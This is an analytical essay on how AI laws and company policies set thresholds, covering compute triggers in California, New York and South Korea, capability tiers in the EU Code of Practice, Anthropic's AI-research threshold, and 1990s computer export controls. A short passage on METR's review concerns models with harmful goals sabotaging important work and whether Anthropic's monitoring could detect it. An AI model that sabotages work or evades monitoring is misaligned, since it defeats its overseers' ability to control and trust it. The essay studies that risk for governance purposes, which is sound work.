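California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, while the order was still in force. An early version of the bill had a capability test as well as the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The test would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Lawmakers replaced this test with one based on cost, so the final bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

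According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a state agency would have updated the definition by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could change the amount of compute but not the $100 million cost threshold, which limited this power. With the chips in the European Commission's worked example, rented at two dollars an hour each, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $112 million. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, a model just above it would have cost about $11 million to train and would still have been exempt under the cost test.

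Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. According to LexBlog, he wanted an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* recounts that he then asked a group of researchers for an alternative, and that their report became the basis of a new law, SB 53. The new law still uses the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold.

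*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the original run and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

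A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much compute on a model, or intends to, so a company that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model is not covered. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and is subject to most of the law's duties, including publishing a safety framework.

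Lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. A committee analysis, the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), lists the changes. Lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

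This fits poorly with the expert report, which called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* (2025). There is still a case for leaving the decision to the legislature, because an official who can change a threshold can also extend the law to companies that elected representatives chose to leave out. But legislation delays updates. If the department recommends a new number at the end of 2026 and the legislature adopts it in the 2027 session, it would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law.

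The review instructions, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, also favour keeping a compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. A definition based on benchmark scores would fail the first condition because developers can't measure a model's score before training it.

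On 18 November 2026, California's governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but only the legislature can change the definition.

### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act originally had a more complex trigger. A model had to take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The act also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if they had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million, a figure that Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* confirms. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

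Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to change it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It also replaces the test based on spending with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

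The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and the attorney general can sue large developers that breach its main duties. The office can make rules to implement the act, but it probably can't use that power to change a number in the statute. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the law.

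Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

South Korea uses the same figure but can change it more easily. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree sets the level at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds further conditions. The duties don't depend on revenue.

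| Measure | Compute trigger (operations) | Financial test | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological sequences | None | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, by yearly regulation | Vetoed September 2024 |
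| SB 53, California | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million, for the extra duties | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million, for the extra duties | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | 10<sup>26</sup>, with further conditions | None | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026 |

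### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations can buy

The number has stayed the same since 2023, but developers have learned to do more with each operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They first needed a way to compare models from different years that nobody had run on the same tests. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is then:

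Score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Since many models take several benchmarks, their scores link old models to new ones through the tests and models in between. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* then describes combining the trend in capability with data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

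Ho and colleagues found that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute a year later. After t years, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations is:

10<sup>26</sup> / 6<sup>t</sup>

If efficiency rose sixfold a year, what took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year, 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two and 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after three. The last figure is less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the figure after three years would be 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, eight times higher but still far below 10<sup>26</sup>.

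The calculation probably understates the compute a small developer would need to catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup>. An efficiency gain measured in the largest runs may therefore shrink when a developer tries to reproduce an old model with a two-hundredth of the compute.

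On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He said public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as clarifying that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. This matters because the California and New York laws also count those stages.

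Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more compute, and he considers 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5 in his calculations. That figure is an outsider's guess, and he had previously overestimated the compute used for some of the smaller Claude models.

One model above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations makes Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but the company's models below the threshold still don't count as frontier models. The safety framework, the report required when a developer releases a model, and the duty to report serious incidents all concern frontier models. For foundation models below the threshold, the law only "encourages" developers to report incidents. A developer could therefore release a model that advances the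 state of the art without any of these duties applying to that model. If all its models stayed below the threshold, the law wouldn't apply to the developer at all.

When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold and bring in developers that lawmakers hadn't meant to cover. Both problems can occur at once, because more companies can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations as chips improve, while the best developers need fewer operations to reach the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the developers that lawmakers hadn't meant to cover, but it would also miss more frontier models.

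### Ways to stay below the line

Better algorithms are the best-documented way for a capable model to stay below 10<sup>26</sup>, and they involve no trick.

Distillation is a documented technique, but its use to avoid these laws is not documented. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train much smaller open models, which markedly improved their reasoning. SB 53 counts the compute used to train the smaller model but doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger one or to generate training data. The European Commission counts compute used to generate training data unless the data are publicly accessible. New York's original distillation clause would have closed much of this gap, but officials would have needed a way to measure whether the small model's capabilities were "similar" to the large one's.

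Reasoning at run time is also well documented, and OpenAI's o1 is the usual example. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations for an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, a thousand times as many. None of these run-time operations count towards the threshold, although the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason does.

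Companies could split up training to avoid a threshold, but none is publicly known to have done so. If two companies each carried out 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the same model, the total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would make it a frontier model. Under SB 53, neither company would clearly be a frontier developer, because the definition refers to "a person" who used the required compute. The law adds up affiliates' revenues but not their operations. A court might well treat the two companies as one developer, particularly if they had a common owner. New York's act makes that easier by defining a person to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert".

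A developer could also train several specialised models separately and combine them, as researchers have done with small models. The state laws don't settle whether the result counts as one model, which would determine whether the training operations should be added together.

### Compute as a first filter

In the best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept most of these problems but argue that compute is the most suitable metric available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Their reasons are largely those of Erben and colleagues, including that developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can check it. They think compute should trigger notification and evaluations, but should not determine what precautions a developer must take. The evaluation results should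 inform those precautions.

Hooker (2024), then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support such rules. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released seven months earlier. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the Llama model about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly a fifth as many. Hooker also criticised setting thresholds so high that almost no existing model reached them, because this meant betting on risks at a scale nobody had observed. If governments must use compute, she would prefer thresholds that move with each year's models, combined with other indicators of risk.

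Her examples don't refute the correlation. Developers still get better models by using more compute with the same methods, and Kaplan, whose disclosure so badly undermined the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But even if the correlation is strong across hundreds of models, a compute threshold can still misclassify a particular one. Heim and Koessler can reply that a filter's mistakes are acceptable if something else catches them.

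That reply works better for some laws than for others. In the EU, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such procedure, so a model that the filter misses stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition. California's lawmakers recognized this in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they accept that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

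The state laws at least leave little legal uncertainty, since a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations knows that SB 53 will apply. Among the American measures, only the definition in Biden's order and the early draft of SB 1047 were attempts to describe capability directly, and neither determined by itself whether a company had duties.

### Regulating the developer

Another response is to apply the rules to companies instead of classifying models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. The rules might cover, for instance, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks arise from how a company operates as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses unreleased models internally.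 A threshold based on one model's training compute is a poor guide to these risks. It also becomes less reliable as developers gain capability through distillation and run-time reasoning.

A spending test would block most of the ways a company can stay under the compute threshold. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research would be covered whether its best model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the rules applied to all its advanced models, it would gain nothing by distilling one of them. Officials would still need a way to identify those models, but they could ask the company, because a low answer would no longer exempt it from regulation altogether.

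California and New York have adopted part of this idea, but they use revenue, and only for developers that have already met the compute threshold. Revenue is a worse measure than spending of what a developer can build. A start-up could spend $1.2 billion on research, earn $20 million and train a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but would not have the duties of a large one. A retailer with $600 million in sales that trained a model just over the compute threshold would have all of those duties, because the law doesn't require the revenue to come from AI. New York dropped a test based on total compute spending, which was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

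Rules aimed at large spenders might miss a small company that builds something dangerous. They do cover the period when a new capability is least understood, because large spenders will usually reach it first. But if efficiency rises sixfold a year, a smaller company may be able to reproduce it before long. At that rate, and at constant chip prices, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 could be matched for about $460,000 three years later, so a fixed dollar threshold for training runs also goes out of date. A test based on a company's total spending should stay useful for longer, because companies that want to stay at the frontier keep increasing their budgets. Specialised models are harder to cover this way, since a laboratory working only on proteins may never spend close to $1 billion.

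Anthropic's own proposal for federal law, published in June 2026, mixes the two approaches. It uses a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations together with thresholds of $500 million for AI revenue and $1 billion for AI research spending, according to Sina Tech's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026). In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft bill with the same compute threshold, arguing that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. By the end of November he was comparing the threshold with leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

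Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, weaken the comparison because they show that a model can advance the frontier with less than a tenth of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Sacks's point about start-ups is stronger, since a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $11 million at two dollars per chip-hour, which many of them can afford. A law that also required developers to meet a financial test would exempt those companies, even if one of them built a dangerous model for $11 million.

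## Laws that leave capability thresholds to developers or officials

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Both laws leave each large developer to write a capability threshold that partly determines what it must do. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also write their own thresholds. US federal officials have intervened in the release of particular models without publishing a criterion.

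### Thresholds in California and New York

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for its frontier models, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Under the statute, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

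Legislators defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident might be a biological attack that the model helped somebody prepare, or a cyberattack that it carried out without meaningful human oversight. Legislators did not specify what level of ability creates such a risk, so each developer has to work that out and decide which tests would reveal it.

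California can enforce the duties to publish a framework and to follow it. The Attorney General can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the compliance-software company Secure Privacy. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that lets novices complete at least 60 per cent of the steps in making a pathogen. Releasing a model that scores 70 per cent without those safeguards would then break the law. If the developer had set the threshold at 90 per cent, the same release would be lawful, and the Attorney General could not use SB 53 to challenge the threshold as too high.

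The developer can also change the figure, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't falsely deny that a model has crossed its threshold. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an optimistic reading of ambiguous test results may well be reasonable.

A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise little. A framework that commits to "appropriate" safeguards is harder to breach than one that commits to a specific number. The $1 million fine is also small for these companies, at 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

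California's lawmakers chose this approach deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis calls it "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency to ensure safety. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also says the duty is to be transparent about how developers define and assess their thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the bill would formalise what many frontier companies already did. The law still improves on a purely voluntary system, in which a company could ignore its framework without legal penalty.

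New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states require developers to explain how they establish thresholds for catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments to the act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The state's new office might use its rulemaking authority to specify what a framework must contain. That could make thresholds easier to compare without requiring the office to set them.

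### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's code requires more detail from signatories. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model.

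For the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, these criteria are tiers of capability, which must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must define measurable tiers in advance but decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

A developer might define three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier can exploit published software flaws, one in the middle tier can find new flaws in small programs, and one in the highest tier can break into a defended company network by itself. The developer might decide to release a middle-tier model only while monitoring users for misuse, and not to release a highest-tier model at all. If a finished model tests in the middle tier, the developer must have the monitoring in place before releasing it.

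AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the tiers as a form of pre-commitment. Companies must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they have a finished model and a launch date, because they are most tempted to find the risk acceptable once they have both. This works only if the tests are also fixed in advance, since a developer that can choose a new test after seeing the results keeps most of its discretion.

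The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. The European Commission could therefore argue that a company's tiers are too lax to satisfy the Act, while California's Attorney General has no comparable duty to rely on. The Commission would still need its own view of where the tiers should be, and it has published no capability figures for judging them.

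### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with safety policies. Anthropic's policy shows how a developer applies a capability threshold it wrote for itself. The threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, and outside reviewers followed it closely through 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. For this second route, automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend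 must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for combined growth of 9-fold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a doubled rate means growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

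The policy therefore specifies a property and a number but not how to measure the property. It refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The EU code requires measurable tiers, which are meant to provide that kind of detail.

Anthropic revised the policy several times during the year. Semafor reported that the February rewrite dropped a pledge to stop training if capabilities reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be sure of safety. Anthropic changed how it applied the research threshold in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

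The July change made clear that Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI were only offsetting a slowdown in progress. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on some capability index, both before and after researchers start using AI heavily, but would now gain only 4 points without it. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace hasn't risen. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. But the example also shows that whether a threshold is met can depend heavily on how a developer interprets its own rule.

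### METR's reviews of the evidence

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence three times before the company declared the threshold met. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

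The October review concerned a different danger, that models with harmful goals might sabotage important work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Material withheld from the public suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

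That is an uncomfortable basis for a low risk rating, because it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

In November METR returned to automated research with much better access. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

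METR's broader assessment took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimated speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On these figures, Anthropic could have been well past a threshold of exactly two or still some way short of it.

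An evaluator with access only to released models would have had even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one sudden jump. The data on unreleased models made that interpretation untenable. A regulator applying such a threshold would therefore need access to a company's internal models.

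According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to protect its research methods, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

### A threshold met by expectation

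Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its stock-market flotation. Zinner compares successive versions of its S-1, which US companies file before selling shares to the public. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Four days later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's public findings that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

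In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card statement concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

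Acting on expectations makes sense for this risk because benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research that produced it is finished. A company that waited for clear results would prepare too late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, and forecasts were among the material that METR could not disclose.

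Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for security threats, pursuing ambitious security research and testing its models' behaviour more thoroughly. The policy doesn't require it to stop training, but does require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Since the company based its decision on models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model triggers this requirement.

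California probably can't enforce any of this. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with SB 53. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Faster AI research is not on that list. Securities law, which punishes misleading statements to investors, may have done more than any AI statute to make the decision public. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

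### Letting developers set the line

The best argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that developers can change them quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them. A legislature would have even more trouble keeping up. Developers also have the internal models and the staff to test them, and METR's work shows how much evidence stays inside the company.

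However, the people who make this judgement also benefit from a favourable answer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust receive the report, but they have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk its rivals already create. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the new risk reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

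Anthropic's November decision is some evidence against the most cynical view, since the company declared a threshold met when it could have defended the opposite conclusion. But the decision had relatively minor consequences for the company. A threshold that required it to halt training would test its honesty much more.

Thresholds also differ between companies. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model can reach the top tier for AI self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. A company whose models were improving three times as fast as before would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. SB 53 allows both definitions, so the same ability can trigger precautions at one company but not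 at the other.

Anthropic itself doesn't defend self-judgement as a permanent arrangement. In its policy, it proposes that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. Developers would still be free to choose their methods but would no longer make the final judgement. The third parties would still need some idea of how much evidence is enough.

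### Officials deciding model by model

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

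*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company may be free to refuse early access, but it knows that the department can take a model off the market, so a request from an official is difficult to distinguish from an order. Under a formal licensing law, the company would at least know what to submit, how long the decision would take and how to appeal.

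There are good reasons to give officials some discretion. They may know about threats they can't disclose, and they can act within days when a model turns out to be dangerous. An unpublished threshold is also harder to game, because developers can't aim just below it.

Undisclosed criteria make official decisions unpredictable. A developer can't test its model against a criterion it has never seen, so it has to guess whether officials will let a release stand. Rivals can't tell whether officials treat them equally, and the public can't tell whether a model was withdrawn because of a real danger. Kaplow's case for vague legal standards doesn't help much here. A court that interprets "reasonable care" publishes its reasons, which guide later drivers. The Trump administration, by contrast, was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration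 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), so other developers can learn little from its decisions.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving such decisions a basis in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals for frontier models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Officials would therefore have to work out much of the test for "dangerous" after the law had passed.

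Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to build towards. Developers would have to rely mostly on the act's evaluations, and how useful those were would depend on whether the regulator published its methods and results. If it didn't, developers could be almost as uncertain as they were in June 2026, though a decision to block a model would have a basis in statute.

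Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The lack of a reliable test would cause more trouble under this bill than under one that only allows officials to intervene. If approval became compulsory before the regulator had such a test, officials would have to hold up every covered model or approve models on their general impression. Holding up every model would put heavy pressure on the regulator to adopt whatever test was available, while relying on general impressions would turn the existing practice into a formal licence without making it much more predictable.

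The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see the kind of evidence that Anthropic let METR examine but not publish. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability largely avoids the measurement problem, because a court can consider what a model did without measuring what it could do, but it applies only after somebody has been harmed.

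The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would then have to measure that rate. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only place it between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the limit were 1.5 times the earlier rate, a company and the government could each cite a different analysis of the benchmarks and disagree about whether the company had complied.

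Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a January 2027 model by July 2028 with about a fifteenth of the compute, so any list of covered models drawn up at passage would need revising before the duties began.

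None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. During any waiting period, large developers would still have to publish and follow their own frameworks under California and New York law. The voluntary federal framework could also continue unless Congress or the president ended it, and export controls would remain available as a backup.

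## Export controls on computers, 1998 to 2023

The US Commerce Department set performance thresholds for exports decades before it made Anthropic withdraw two models. From the early 1990s until 2006, it rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and exporters needed a licence to send the fastest ones to countries such as China and Russia. Researchers advising the government concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but officials took another eleven years to replace it.

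### What MTOPS measured

Governments use fast computers to design weapons, break codes and run military operations. Nuclear weapons were a particular worry, because a country with data from earlier tests can simulate explosions instead of setting them off. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites an Energy Department study that found fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if all tests were banned. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, and a country building its first, simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

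An MTOPS score expressed a computer's "composite theoretical performance". Exporters calculated it from the machine's specifications, without running any test. The formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. An operation on a number W bits long counted as

1/3 + W/96

of a full operation, so a 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 16-bit operation as 0.5. Extra processors counted for slightly less than the first. By the estimates in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), one Intel Xeon processor scored 1,283 MTOPS and each additional one added about 1,100, so a computer with eight of them scored 1,283 + 7 × 1,100 = 8,983.

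The score was a theoretical maximum, so a higher-scoring computer could still be slower at a particular job, such as simulating the airflow around a missile.

### A number in the statute

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third contained about 50 countries that raised security concerns, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers only up to 2,000.

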